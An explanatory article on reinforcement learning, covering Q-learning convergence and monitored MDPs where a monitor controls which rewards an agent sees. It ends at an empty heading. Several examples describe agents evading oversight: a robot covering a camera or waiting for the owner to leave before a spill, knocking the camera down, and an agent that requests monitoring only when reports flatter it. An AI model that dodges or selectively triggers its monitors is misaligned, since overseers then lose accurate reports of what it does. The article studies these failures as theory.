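# Reinforcement learning from a proxy reward monitor: convergence and reward tampering

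## Rewards, policies and Q-learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program that makes decisions, such as a robot's controller) learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Most of the theory assumes that the agent sees its reward after every action. In practice, the reward often comes from a sensor, a human supervisor or another program, any of which can fail to report it, report it wrongly, or be influenced by the agent. Whether the agent can still learn the best behaviour in these cases is a mathematical question, and the answer builds on a theorem about Q-learning, a simple algorithm that Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989.

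### Markov decision processes

The usual model of the agent's problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, 2026) defines it by five elements: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function R(s, a), and a discount factor γ. "Markov" means these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The classical results concern finite MDPs, which have finitely many states and actions.

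A policy is a rule for choosing actions that gives the probability of each action in each state. The discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1, sets how much future rewards count. A reward that arrives k steps from now is multiplied by γᵏ, and the agent aims to maximize the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ….

Suppose a robot is in either the hall or the kitchen, and at each step it can stay or move. Staying in the kitchen, where it washes dishes, gives a reward of 1. Moving from the hall to the kitchen gives a reward of −1, because the robot has to climb a ramp. The other two choices give 0. Nothing is random, and γ is 0.9.

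To compare actions one needs the Q-function. For a policy π, Q^π(s, a) is the expected discounted total from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. Q∗ is the same quantity when the agent behaves as well as possible afterwards, and it satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

Q∗(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) max_b Q∗(s′, b)

In words, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action b in the next state. For the robot, staying in the kitchen forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Moving there from the hall is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. The other two choices earn no reward and end with the robot in the hall, so each is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2.

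| State and action | Reward R | Optimal value Q∗ |
|---|---|---|
| Hall, stay | 0 | 7.2 |
| Hall, move | −1 | 8 |
| Kitchen, stay | 1 | 10 |
| Kitchen, move | 0 | 7.2 |

This table gives an optimal policy, which is to take the action with the largest value in each state. In the hall, that action has the worse immediate reward. If the discount factor γ were below 0.5, the dishes would be too far off to justify taking the ramp, and the robot would do best to stay in the hall.

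### The Q-learning update

Solving the Bellman equation directly requires P and R, which a learning agent usually does not have. Q-learning needs neither. The agent keeps a table with one estimate Q(s, a) for each pair of state and action, fills it with arbitrary starting values, and changes one entry per step. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in s′, it computes

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) ]

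The expression in brackets is the target, a new estimate of the action's value based on one observed reward and the agent's current estimates for the next state. The step size α, between 0 and 1, determines how far the old estimate moves towards the target.

Suppose all four of the robot's estimates start at 0 and α is 0.5. The robot moves from the hall to the kitchen and receives −1. The target is −1 + 0.9 × 0 = −1, so the estimate for moving out of the hall falls to −0.5. The robot then stays in the kitchen and receives 1. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1, so the estimate for staying there rises to 0.5. When the robot stays again, the reward is still 1, but the target is now 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.45 because the previous update raised the estimate for staying. The new estimate is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.45 = 0.975.

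Each further stay closes 5 per cent of the remaining gap between the estimate for staying and its true value of 10. Once the estimate passes about 1.11, the target for moving out of the hall also becomes positive. Rewards earned late in a sequence of actions thus gradually raise the estimates of the actions that led to them.

After the first update, the estimate for moving out of the hall is −0.5 and the estimate for staying there is 0. If someone carried the robot back to the hall at that point and it always took the action with the highest estimate, it would stay there forever. Each stay would give a reward of 0 and leave the estimate for staying at 0, so the robot would never learn that moving is worth 8.

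### The convergence theorem

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the estimates reach the true values in the long run. Take a finite MDP with bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1. For each pair of state and action, let α₁, α₂, α₃ and so on be the step sizes that the agent applies on its successive visits to that pair. If for every pair

α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … = ∞ and α₁² + α₂² + α₃² + … < ∞,

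then every estimate Q(s, a) converges to Q∗(s, a) with probability 1. The proof also requires a table with a separate entry for each pair. Watkins had already shown that Q-learning may fail to converge correctly with other representations, a limitation that matters for any system that stores its estimates in a neural network.

The two sums are the Robbins-Monro conditions, named after a 1951 paper by Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro on finding an unknown quantity from noisy samples. The first condition keeps the steps large enough to overcome any bad initial guess. If the step sizes were 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, they would sum to only 1, and about 29 per cent of the initial guess would always remain in the estimate. The second condition makes the steps eventually small enough for noise to average out. A constant step size of 0.5 violates the second condition, which did no harm above because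 nothing in the robot's world is random, but with noisy rewards the estimates would keep fluctuating. Step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on satisfy both conditions, and a running average uses exactly these steps.

The theorem also requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. Regehr and Ayoub (2021), in *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely*, point out that requiring the first sum to be infinite already implies this, since finitely many steps of size at most 1 cannot add up to infinity. Watkins and Dayan call it the most important condition implicit in their theorem and concede that it may look strong, but they argue that no method could guarantee an optimal policy with less. The condition restricts the environment as well as the agent. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) describes how it fails when a group of states has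 no exit. An agent that enters the group stays there, so it visits every state outside only finitely often. For example, a robot that falls down a staircase it cannot climb can't return to the states at the top, however much it explores.

Bounded rewards keep the values finite. If no reward exceeds M in absolute value, no optimal value exceeds M/(1 − γ). For the robot, this limit is 1/0.1 = 10, which is exactly the value of staying in the kitchen. Estimates that start within the limit stay within it.

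In *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, Zhang (2025) has since verified a version of the result in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. It was the first such proof for Q-learning. In this version, the agent follows a fixed policy, and the step size depends on the total time elapsed instead of the number of visits to each state-action pair.

### Exploration that becomes greedy

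Q-learning can learn the optimal values however the agent picks its actions, as long as every state-action pair keeps occurring. An agent that always acts at random will therefore learn these values but never use them to choose its actions. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, defined a class of exploration rules that avoid this. A rule is GLIE, "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration", if the agent tries each action infinitely often in every state that it visits infinitely often, and in the limit always takes the action with the highest estimated value. With such a rule, Q-learning learns the optimal values and the agent's behaviour also becomes optimal.

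Their simplest example is a form of ε-greedy exploration, where the agent takes a random action with probability ε and the highest-rated action otherwise. They set ε to c/n(s), where n(s) is the number of visits so far to the current state and c is between 0 and 1. The probability of a random action then shrinks to zero, but slowly enough that the probabilities add up to infinity (as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does), which guarantees infinitely many random actions. With c/n(s)², the sum would be finite and the agent would eventually stop exploring. The guarantee also requires every state to be reachable from every other.

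A GLIE rule combined with a badly chosen step size can violate the first Robbins-Monro condition. Under ε = c/n(s) with two actions, the agent tries the inferior action on its i-th visit to a state with probability c/(2i). If the step size were 1/t, where t is the total number of steps taken, the step size on that visit would be at most 1/i. The expected sum of the step sizes applied to the inferior action would then be at most c/2 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), which is finite, so the condition would fail. Basing the step size on a separate count of visits to each state-action pair removes the problem. Zhang's version doesn't need these counters because, under a fixed policy and moderate assumptions about the environment, each pair recurs at a steady rate.

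### Why the estimates settle

The Bellman operator turns any table of values Q into a new table. The new entry for each state-action pair (s, a) is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) max_b Q(s′, b). Q∗ is the operator's fixed point, the table that the operator leaves unchanged.

When the operator is applied to two different tables, the reward R(s, a) cancels from the difference between the results. Each entry of that difference is γ times an average, over next states, of the difference between the two tables' maxima. If matching entries in the original tables differ by at most D, the maxima in any state also differ by at most D, so matching entries in the new tables differ by at most γD. Because γ is below 1, the operator is a contraction, meaning that it shrinks every distance by a fixed factor below 1. Stefan Banach proved that a contraction has exactly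 one fixed point, which repeated application approaches from any start. If the robot starts with a table of zeros, its largest error is 10. The error falls to 9 after one application, 8.1 after two, and below 1 after 22.

A learning agent does not know R and P, so it cannot apply the operator. Its target instead uses one sampled reward and one sampled next state. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats the difference between the target and its expectation as noise with mean zero, which leaves an error that contracts by γ on average. Because rewards are bounded, no error exceeds some number D, and the expected target for every pair lies within γD of the true value. If every pair is visited infinitely often with Robbins-Monro step sizes, the effects of the old estimate and the noise vanish, so with γ at 0.9 every error eventually stays below, say, 0.95D. Repeating the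 argument with each new bound shows that the errors converge to zero.

### The reward that the agent is judged on

Because R(s, a) cancels in that subtraction, the contraction works equally well for any reward function. The estimates therefore converge to the fixed point for whatever rewards the agent receives on average. These are the values that matter only if the received rewards match, on average, the rewards on which the agent is judged.

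The classical proofs use this premise with little comment. Watkins and Dayan define the reward as a random number whose mean depends only on the state and action. They imagine writing each step of experience, including its reward, on a card, and they build an artificial decision process by drawing from the deck. Q-learning's current estimates are exactly the optimal values of that process. As the deck grows, the process approaches the real one, "since its raw data are unbiased". Singh and colleagues also need the expected reward received, given the state and action, to equal R(s, a), and they write this as an equation. In ordinary reinforcement learning it is true by definition, because the number the agent receives is the reward.

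The theorem still covers a sensor with random errors if its reports are right on average, as when it reports 3 on a random third of the robot's stays in the kitchen and 0 on the rest. A systematic error, however, can lead the robot to learn the wrong policy. Suppose a faulty camera reports 1 instead of 0 whenever the robot stays in the hall. The reported rewards still meet every condition of the theorem, so the estimates converge with probability 1, to 10 for staying in the hall and 8 for moving to the kitchen. A robot that starts in the hall therefore learns to stay there and earns a true total of 0, while the best policy earns 8.

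A report may also be missing, as when nobody is home to judge the washing-up, or it may depend on the agent's actions, as when the robot can cover the camera. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) models these failures mathematically by putting a separate process, the monitor, between the reward and the agent.

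## The monitor and the proxy reward

A monitored MDP combines an environment, which is an ordinary MDP like the robot's hall and kitchen, with a monitor, which determines what the agent sees of the environment's rewards. Parisi and colleagues give the monitor its own states, actions and rewards, so an agent can learn how its monitor works and act to see more of the environment's rewards.

### The components

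The superscript e marks parts of the environment, and the superscript m marks parts of the monitor. The environment has states s^e, actions a^e, a transition rule P^e(s^e′ | s^e, a^e) and a reward function R^e(s^e, a^e), as in any MDP. It generates a reward r^e at every step, but the agent does not see this reward directly.

The monitor has states s^m, such as "camera on" and "camera off", and actions a^m, such as pressing the camera's switch. Its transition rule is P^m(s^m′ | s^m, s^e, a^m, a^e). Because this rule includes the environment's state and action, ordinary behaviour can affect the monitor, as when a robot drives out of the camera's range. The environment's transition rule does not depend on the monitor's state or action. The monitor also generates a monitor reward r^m from its own reward function R^m(s^m, a^m), and the agent always sees this reward. The monitor reward is often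 negative, for example to reflect the cost of running the camera, but it can be positive.

The remaining component is the monitor function M, which turns the environment reward, the monitor state and the monitor action into the proxy reward r̂^e:

r̂^e ~ M(r^e, s^m, a^m)

The proxy reward is either a number or the symbol ⊥, which means that the agent observed no reward. The agent can learn something about its action from a report of 0, but not from ⊥. The sign ~ means that the report may be random, as with a camera that fails one time in ten. The environment state is not an input to M, so if reports depend on the robot's location, the monitor state has to record whether the robot is within range.

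The definition does not require a reported number to be correct. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) note in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* that M could return any real number, even one unrelated to the environment reward. They rule this out by assuming a truthful monitor, which reports either the exact reward or ⊥. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, by contrast, studies false rewards.

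A single discount factor γ covers both processes. The agent aims to maximize the expected value of

(r₀^e + r₀^m) + γ(r₁^e + r₁^m) + γ²(r₂^e + r₂^m) + …

This sum contains the environment reward r^e, not the proxy reward r̂^e, so the agent must maximize a quantity that it may see only in part or in altered form. An ordinary MDP is the special case in which the agent sees every environment reward, the monitor reward is always 0, and the monitor has only one state and one action (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026, *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*).

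### One step in the life of a household robot

Parisi and colleagues illustrate the model with a household robot that receives positive rewards for cleaning dishes and negative rewards for spilling water. Its feedback comes from the owner and from sensors in the home.

To put numbers on the example, suppose that only the owner gives feedback. The monitor has two states, owner home and owner away, and two actions, do nothing and phone the owner. A phone call costs 0.2, and if the owner is away, it brings the owner home by the next step with probability 0.5. The owner reports every reward when at home and none when away. Spilling water has an environment reward of −5. If the robot is in the kitchen while the owner is away, a time step could run as follows:

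1. The robot observes both states, "kitchen" and "owner away".
2. It chooses one action for each process. In the environment it carries an overfull bucket, and in the monitor it does nothing.
3. Water spills. The environment generates r^e = −5 and moves to its next state, a kitchen with a wet floor.
4. The monitor function takes −5, "owner away" and "do nothing" as inputs and returns ⊥. The monitor generates r^m = 0 and moves to its own next state.
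5. The robot receives the pair (⊥, 0) and observes the two new states.

This step adds −5 to the robot's total. If the owner had been home, the robot would have received (−5, 0), and the step would also have added −5. If the robot had phoned the owner while spilling the water, it would have received (⊥, −0.2), because the monitor function uses the monitor state at the start of the step, when the owner was still out. That step would have added −5.2.

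The monitor changes what the agent sees of the environment reward, but never the reward itself, and the rest of the theory depends on this. A robot that waits for the owner to leave before it carries the bucket, or that covers a camera first, avoids the report but still loses the 5. Kazemipour and colleagues give the example of a human supervisor who walks away. The agent stops seeing rewards, but its task is the same because the supervisor would give the same rewards if present. The monitor's own penalties also count towards the agent's total, but the agent can see them.

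A monitored MDP models the monitor as a fixed process with no goals, even when the monitor represents a person, and the agent is the only decision-maker. Parisi and colleagues contrast this with Bayesian persuasion, a model in which one party controls what another observes and uses that control for its own benefit.

### Why an optimal policy always exists

The environment generates a reward at every step, seen or unseen, so every policy has a definite value. To find the best one, combine the two processes into a single MDP. Its joint state s is the pair (s^e, s^m), its joint action a is the pair (a^e, a^m), and its reward is r^e + r^m. The probability of the next joint state is a product:

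P(s′ | s, a) = P^e(s^e′ | s^e, a^e) × P^m(s^m′ | s^m, s^e, a^m, a^e)

The Bellman equation for this combined MDP is

Q∗(s, a) = R^e(s^e, a^e) + R^m(s^m, a^m) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) max_b Q∗(s′, b)

With finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards and γ below 1, the contraction argument applies as before, so the equation has exactly one solution. An optimal policy takes the action with the largest value in each joint state.

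The monitor function M does not appear in the equation, so two monitored MDPs that differ only in M have the same optimal policies, even if one monitor reveals every reward and the other always returns ⊥. Someone who knew all the rewards and transition rules could compute an optimal policy and install it in the robot. The robot could then follow it without ever seeing an environment reward, because the policy depends only on the joint state.

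To learn the policy, Q-learning needs a target that includes r^e + r^m. It can't compute this target when the monitor returns ⊥, because the sum of ⊥ and a number is undefined. If the monitor always returns ⊥, the robot would have exactly the same experience even if spilling water earned 5 and cleaning dishes earned −5, so no algorithm could find the right policy both for these rewards and for the original ones.

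The best behaviour may also be uninformative. The household robot's optimal policy never includes phoning the owner, since a call carries a penalty of 0.2 and affects only what the robot sees. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) gives a similar example in a corridor with a small coin at the left end and a large coin at the right end. The agent starts one cell away from the small coin and can press a button to turn the monitor on or off. While the monitor is on, it reports exact rewards and gives a penalty of 1 per step. While it is off, every report is ⊥. If the discount factor is high enough, the optimal policy is to walk to the large coin with the monitor off, so the agent earns the coin's reward without observing it. However, an agent that has never turned the monitor on cannot know which coin is worth more, so it must first act suboptimally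 by turning the monitor on.

Whether an agent can learn an optimal policy depends on properties of the monitor that do not affect whether one exists, mainly whether the monitor eventually shows every reward and whether it is truthful.

### A chain of three states

Replacing ⊥ with 0 makes the Q-learning target computable, but Parisi and colleagues show with a small example why this fails. An agent moves along a line of three states, A, B and C. Moving from B to A gives a reward of −10, and moving back gives 2. Moving from B to C gives −1, and moving back gives 1. From A or C the agent can only return to B, so B is the only state where it has a choice.

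At every move the agent also decides whether to ask for monitoring, which carries no penalty. If it asks, it sees the exact reward; otherwise it sees ⊥. The table gives three sets of rewards: the true rewards; the rewards as they appear to an agent that reads ⊥ as 0 and asks only when asking makes a move look better; and the rewards the agent would see if the monitor clipped its reports to between −1 and 1.

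| Move | True reward | Apparent reward if ⊥ counts as 0 | Clipped report |
|---|---|---|---|
| B to A | −10 | 0 (does not ask) | −1 |
| A to B | 2 | 2 (asks) | 1 |
| B to C | −1 | 0 (does not ask) | −1 |
| C to B | 1 | 1 (asks) | 1 |
| Round trip B–A–B | −8 | 2 | 0 |
| Round trip B–C–B | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The best policy is to alternate between B and C. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that starts in B gets a return of about −0.5 from this policy, compared with about −43 from alternating between B and A.

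An agent that reads ⊥ as 0 reaches the opposite conclusion. Because it can choose whether to be monitored, each move appears to be worth its true reward or 0, whichever is larger. The agent declines monitoring on the way to A, so it reads the −10 as 0, and asks for monitoring on the way back, so it sees the 2. The round trip through A therefore appears to earn 2, although its true reward is −8. The agent's estimates of the discounted return from B converge to about 9.5 for going to A and 8.6 for going to C once and to A from then on, so it keeps choosing A.

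Replacing ⊥ with a very low number creates a different problem. If the agent treats ⊥ as −20, each move appears to be worth the larger of its true reward and −20. That is always the true reward, so the agent chooses the right round trip, but it also asks for monitoring on every move, forever. If monitoring carried a penalty of 0.2, the agent would keep incurring it for reports it no longer needed.

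Clipping, which Parisi and colleagues describe as common practice in reinforcement learning, makes the two round trips look identical. Each consists of a −1 followed by a 1, so the agent has no reason to prefer C to A. This error is harder to correct than a misreading of ⊥. A better algorithm can fix a misreading of ⊥ when the monitor reports true rewards, because the agent can ask on every move and learn all four. With clipping, the monitor reports −1 for both moves out of B, and no algorithm can tell from the reports that the true reward for one of them is −10.

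### Hidden states and sparse rewards

A monitored MDP resembles several older models in which an agent lacks information. The best known is the partially observable MDP, or POMDP, which *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits to a 1965 paper by Karl Åström. The agent in a POMDP receives observations that depend on its state but does not see the state itself, as when a robot in the dark can feel a wall but can't tell which room it is in. It has to infer its state from what it has observed so far.

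In a standard POMDP, the agent sees its rewards but not the full state. In a monitored MDP, the robot sees both the environment state (which room it is in) and the monitor state (whether the owner is home), but it may not see the reward for its last action. It can therefore explore the house and learn both transition rules even when every reward is missing. Parisi and colleagues call a model that combines partly hidden states with missing rewards a Mon-POMDP.

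Other researchers have studied settings where the agent's choices determine whether it sees its state, rather than its reward as in the monitored MDP. In *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations* (Ryabchenko and Mou, 2025), each action has its own probability of revealing the full state. In *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization* (Bellinger, Coles and colleagues, 2020), the agent can choose to observe the state, but a penalty for doing so is subtracted from its total reward.

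Missing rewards are also easy to confuse with sparse rewards, which *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) defines as zero almost everywhere and non-zero only at the end of a task. A chess program that receives 1 for a win and 0 for every earlier move has sparse rewards, but it sees all of them, and each 0 is the move's actual reward. A common remedy for sparse rewards is to give the agent a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. In a monitored MDP, these bonuses may help the agent find situations where it can see rewards, but they can't replace the missing rewards because they contain no information about them.

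Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling use their corridor to show that frequent, informative rewards do not solve the problem either. They consider an optimistic agent, which starts with a high estimate for everything it has not tried and lowers the estimate when it observes a lower reward. With the monitor off, visiting a coin produces ⊥, so the estimates for both coins stay equally high and the agent keeps going to the nearer, smaller one. It does the same even if every empty cell gives a visible penalty proportional to its distance from the large coin. The agent then sees a useful reward at every step except when it reaches a coin. Its estimates for the two coins therefore remain equal, and it takes the small one because that ends the penalties sooner.

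### Paying to see rewards

The setting closest to the monitored MDP is active reinforcement learning, in which the agent can pay to observe its reward. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) motivates it with a medical trial where the treatments are cheap but a doctor's assessment of the result costs £5,000 per patient. In *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020), the agent chooses an action at each step and decides whether to pay a fixed query cost c to observe the reward. It tries to maximize its total reward, including the rewards it did not observe, minus its query costs. Schulze and Evans already used ⊥ for the result of an action without a query.

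Some rewards aren't worth querying. Schulze and Evans describe a path that forks only near its end. Every policy collects the same rewards before the fork, so the agent should query only the rewards that depend on its choice there. Ordinary Q-learning with random exploration handles such decisions badly because a query lowers the value of any action by c. The agent therefore learns to avoid queries for every action, including those whose rewards it still needs to see.

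Active reinforcement learning corresponds to a monitored MDP with one monitor state and two monitor actions, ask (with a monitor reward of −c) and do not ask (with a monitor reward of 0). Monitored MDPs can also represent a phone call that the owner does not answer, a camera that works in only one room, and a monitor that alters the reward. Krueger and colleagues anticipated part of this generalization. They observed that keeping a person available to answer immediately is costly, and suggested a query cost that varies with the situation.

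Partial monitoring is an older theory of the same difficulty, mostly for problems without states. It generalizes the multi-armed bandit, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees what it gained or lost. In partial monitoring, the learner does not see its loss directly. Antos, Bartók and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games*, give the example of an orchard that must either sell or taste each apple. Selling a rotten apple brings a loss of 1, and so does tasting a healthy one, because the orchard can then no longer sell it. Only tasting reveals whether the apple was rotten.

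The theory measures difficulty by regret, the learner's total loss minus the loss of the best single option in hindsight. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018), in *Cleaning up the neighborhood*, completed a classification of all finite games of this kind against an adversary who fixes the outcomes in advance. Over n rounds, the worst-case regret of the best possible learner is zero in trivial games. It grows roughly like n^(1/2) in easy games, roughly like n^(2/3) in hard games, and in proportion to n in hopeless games.

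Their simplified spam filter shows how a game's difficulty depends on the loss incurred to get information. The filter labels each email as spam or not spam and loses 1 for every mistake, but it gets no feedback on which labels were mistakes. It can instead answer "don't know", which reveals the true label for a loss of c. If c is above 1/2, the game is hard. If c is positive but at most 1/2, the game is easy, because "don't know" is then no worse than guessing when spam and legitimate mail are equally common. Without the "don't know" option, the game is hopeless, as is a monitored MDP whose monitor always returns ⊥.

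Krueger and colleagues apply the classification to bandits with a query cost. The query cost moves bandits from the easy class, where worst-case regret over n rounds grows as n^(1/2), to the hard class, where it grows as n^(2/3). Over a million rounds, this can raise worst-case regret about tenfold, from 1,000 to 10,000, ignoring constant factors.

These rates do not carry over directly to monitored MDPs. In the finite games, the learner knows the loss and feedback for every combination of option and outcome in advance, and only the outcomes are hidden. An agent in a monitored MDP typically starts without knowing the rewards or the transition rules. Its actions also have lasting effects. For example, a robot that breaks a sensor today may see no rewards tomorrow. Parisi and colleagues believe theirs is the first model of partial monitoring for such sequential decisions.

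### Why the monitor is a separate process

Parisi and colleagues object to describing the household robot with an ordinary MDP and a delayed reward. In that model, the robot spills water while the owner is out, and the penalty arrives when the owner comes home to a wet floor. The penalty then depends on events long past, so either the reward is no longer Markov or the state must include a long record of what the robot did. The robot must also work out which of its many actions caused the penalty. If the floor dries before the owner returns, or if the robot spills water only where the owner never looks, the penalty never arrives and the spill counts as harmless in the model.

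Another alternative is to keep the immediate reward but merge the environment and the monitor into one state, such as "kitchen, owner away". The proof that an optimal policy exists uses this merged state, which is harmless there. But a learning algorithm that uses it ignores the fact that the environment reward depends only on the environment's state and action.

Suppose the house has 50 environment states and the robot has 4 environment actions, along with the two monitor states and two monitor actions from before. An agent that keeps the processes separate has 200 environment rewards to learn, and it can apply what it learns from spills the owner sees to spills the owner does not see. An agent that treats every combination of joint state and joint action as unrelated has 800 rewards to learn, and for 400 of them the owner is away and no report can arrive. Parisi and colleagues acknowledge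 that an agent with a merged state could reach the same conclusions if its designers built in the right kind of generalization, but they regard this as a difficult problem in itself.

Separation also helps the agent decide when to experiment. If the robot has learned that the owner reports rewards when at home, it can try unfamiliar actions then and be careful at other times. It can also reuse what it has learned. If it is given new chores in the same house, it can still predict when the owner is likely to be home, and if it moves to a house where nobody supervises it, it can continue the chores it learned under supervision.

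These advantages depend on drawing the boundary between environment and monitor correctly. For example, vacuuming at night might earn −3 when the owner is home, because it disturbs them, but 1 when the house is empty. The owner's presence then changes the environment reward as well as the report, so it has to be part of the environment state. The robot can no longer use a report from a night when the owner was home to learn the reward for vacuuming an empty house, and if the owner is its only source of feedback, it will never see that reward.

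## Ergodicity and truthfulness: what each assumption rules out

An agent in a monitored MDP can sometimes learn an optimal policy even though many of its rewards are missing. In their main proposition, Parisi and colleagues claim that three properties make this possible. These concern which states the agent can reach, which rewards it eventually sees, and whether the reported rewards are exact. The three properties are enough when an action always gives the same reward in the same state. When rewards are random, the guarantee also needs a condition that the proposition leaves out.

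### The properties and the proposition

The definitions are as follows:

1. A monitored MDP is an ergodic process if the agent can reach any joint state from any other, given infinite exploration. An agent that explores forever then visits every joint state infinitely often.
2. A monitor function is ergodic if, for every pair of environment state and environment action, the agent will observe a proxy reward other than ⊥, given infinite exploration.
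3. A monitor is truthful if, at every time step, the proxy reward r̂^e either equals the environment reward r^e or is ⊥.

Parisi and colleagues state in their proposition that there is an algorithm that converges to an optimal policy in any monitored MDP with all three properties and finitely many states and actions.

The same algorithm has to work in all of these cases. The claim would be trivial for a single monitored MDP, because an algorithm could start with the optimal policy and never change it. To prove the proposition, Parisi and colleagues use a version of Q-learning with a table that stores a running average of the reported rewards for each pair of environment state and environment action. They add that their conditions may not be necessary, and in fact an agent can sometimes do without a reward it never sees, or learn from false reports.

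The definition of an ergodic process needs a small correction because, read literally, it covers every combination of an environment state and a monitor state, including impossible ones. If the monitor state records whether the robot is in view of a kitchen camera, the combination "in the hall, in view" never occurs, so the agent cannot reach it. Parisi and colleagues suggest the agent's distance from a sensor as a possible monitor state, so they presumably mean only the combinations that can occur.

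### How often a reward must appear

The 2024 definition of an ergodic monitor function does not specify how often the agent must see each reward. One report is enough to learn an action's average reward if the action always gives the same reward, but not if it gives 0 or 3 at random. Just after the proposition, Parisi and colleagues remark that the agent will observe every environment reward infinitely often, but the definition does not require this.

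Kazemipour and colleagues put the requirement into the definition. For every pair of environment state and environment action, there must be at least one pair of monitor state and monitor action for which

P( r̂^e ≠ ⊥ infinitely often | s, a ) = 1,

given infinite exploration. Here s and a are the joint state and joint action. The monitor may hide the reward in every other monitor state, as long as there is one in which the agent keeps seeing it. Mohammedalamen and Bowling use a third wording, in which the agent observes each reward "with some nonzero probability".

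In a finite ergodic process these wordings are equivalent. The monitor function is a fixed rule, so each joint state and joint action has a fixed probability p of producing a visible reward. If p is zero in every monitor state, the agent never sees the reward. If p is positive somewhere, the probability of seeing nothing in the next n visits there is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows, so an agent that returns infinitely often will see the reward infinitely often. For example, Kazemipour and colleagues test a monitor that shows rewards only 5 per cent of the time when it is on, so the probability of seeing nothing in 100 such visits is about 0.6 per cent.

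The 2024 and 2025 definitions differ when the process is not ergodic. For example, if a camera can photograph each chore only once, the robot sees every reward once, which satisfies the 2024 definition but not the 2025 one. If the rewards are random, one photograph of each is not enough to learn their averages.

### Breaking one property at a time

A single trap can violate the ergodicity assumption, even when the monitor is truthful. Suppose the robot starts on a landing with one staircase down to the garden and another down to the cellar, and it can go down stairs but not up. Tidying earns 1 per step in the garden and 2 per step in the cellar. The owner watches everywhere and reports every reward exactly, so the monitor is truthful and never hides a reward. Even so, once the robot enters the garden or the cellar, it can never leave to learn what it would have earned in the other.

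If the rewards of the garden and the cellar were swapped, everything the robot experienced before its choice would be the same, so no algorithm can be sure of choosing correctly in both versions of the house. More exploration would not help, because the robot can explore only one staircase. If someone carried it back to the landing every evening, however, the process would be ergodic and the robot could compare the two staircases.

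The definition allows the way back to be slow. Some of Kazemipour and colleagues' test environments contain holes in which each of the agent's actions has only a 10 per cent chance of working. An agent that falls in eventually gets out, after ten steps on average, so a hole is not a trap. The definition would still be satisfied if the chance were one in a billion.

The monitor can also contain a trap. If the robot knocks the only camera off its shelf and nobody replaces it, the robot can still go to every room, but it can never return to a joint state in which the camera works. How much this limits learning depends on which rewards the robot has already seen. If every action always gives the same reward and the robot has seen all of these rewards, its reward table is complete and it can still learn the optimal policy.

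Some violations of the ergodicity assumption are harmless. For example, a household robot cannot return to the box it was delivered in, so its environment is not strictly ergodic. But the robot will never have to act in the box again, so it loses nothing by failing to learn what to do there.

Suppose the robot can move freely between the rooms and the owner reports rewards exactly, but never for the attic. Then only the ergodicity of the monitor function fails. However often the robot mops the attic floor, the report is always ⊥. Mopping might earn 1 because the floor is dirty, or −5 because water drips through the ceiling below, which the robot does not see. The robot's experience is the same in both cases, so no algorithm can find the right policy for both.

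Clipping the reports violates only the truthfulness property. In the chain of three states A, B and C, the agent can return to every state and can ask for a report on every move, so the other two properties hold. But because the reports are clipped, with a discount factor of 0.9 the agent's estimates for the two moves out of B both converge to about −0.53, so it has no reason to avoid A.

### A monitor that switches off for good

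One of the monitors in Parisi and colleagues' experiments seems to violate ergodicity. The agent moves around a grid of nine cells, and an episode (one attempt at the task) ends when the agent reaches the goal or after 50 steps. The monitor is on at the start of every episode. At each step it stays on with probability 0.8, so it remains on for five steps on average if the episode is long enough. Once off, it stays off until the episode ends, whatever the agent does.

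Once the monitor turns off, it therefore stays off for the rest of the episode. Parisi and colleagues still list this case among those that satisfy all the conditions of their proposition, which is correct only because episodes restart. If the end of an episode counts as a move back to the starting cell with the monitor on, the agent can reach every joint state again. No cell is more than four moves from the start, so an agent that heads straight for a cell arrives with the monitor still on with probability at least 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. Over infinitely many episodes, it sees every reward infinitely often.

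Another of their monitors depends on restarts in the same way. It runs on a battery that starts each episode with seven units of charge and loses one unit for every step that the monitor is on. When the battery is empty, the monitor stays off until a new episode recharges the battery.

Restarting a simulator takes one line of code, but in a house somebody has to carry the robot back to its starting point and replace the battery. A robot that works unattended for a year is in one long episode. With the monitor that switches off at random, it would see about five rewards at the beginning and none for the rest of the year.

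Whether a monitored MDP is ergodic can therefore depend on how people run the robot as well as on the house and the camera. The same robot might satisfy the proposition's ergodicity assumption during training, when engineers reset it every few minutes, and violate it after delivery.

### A monitor that shows only good outcomes

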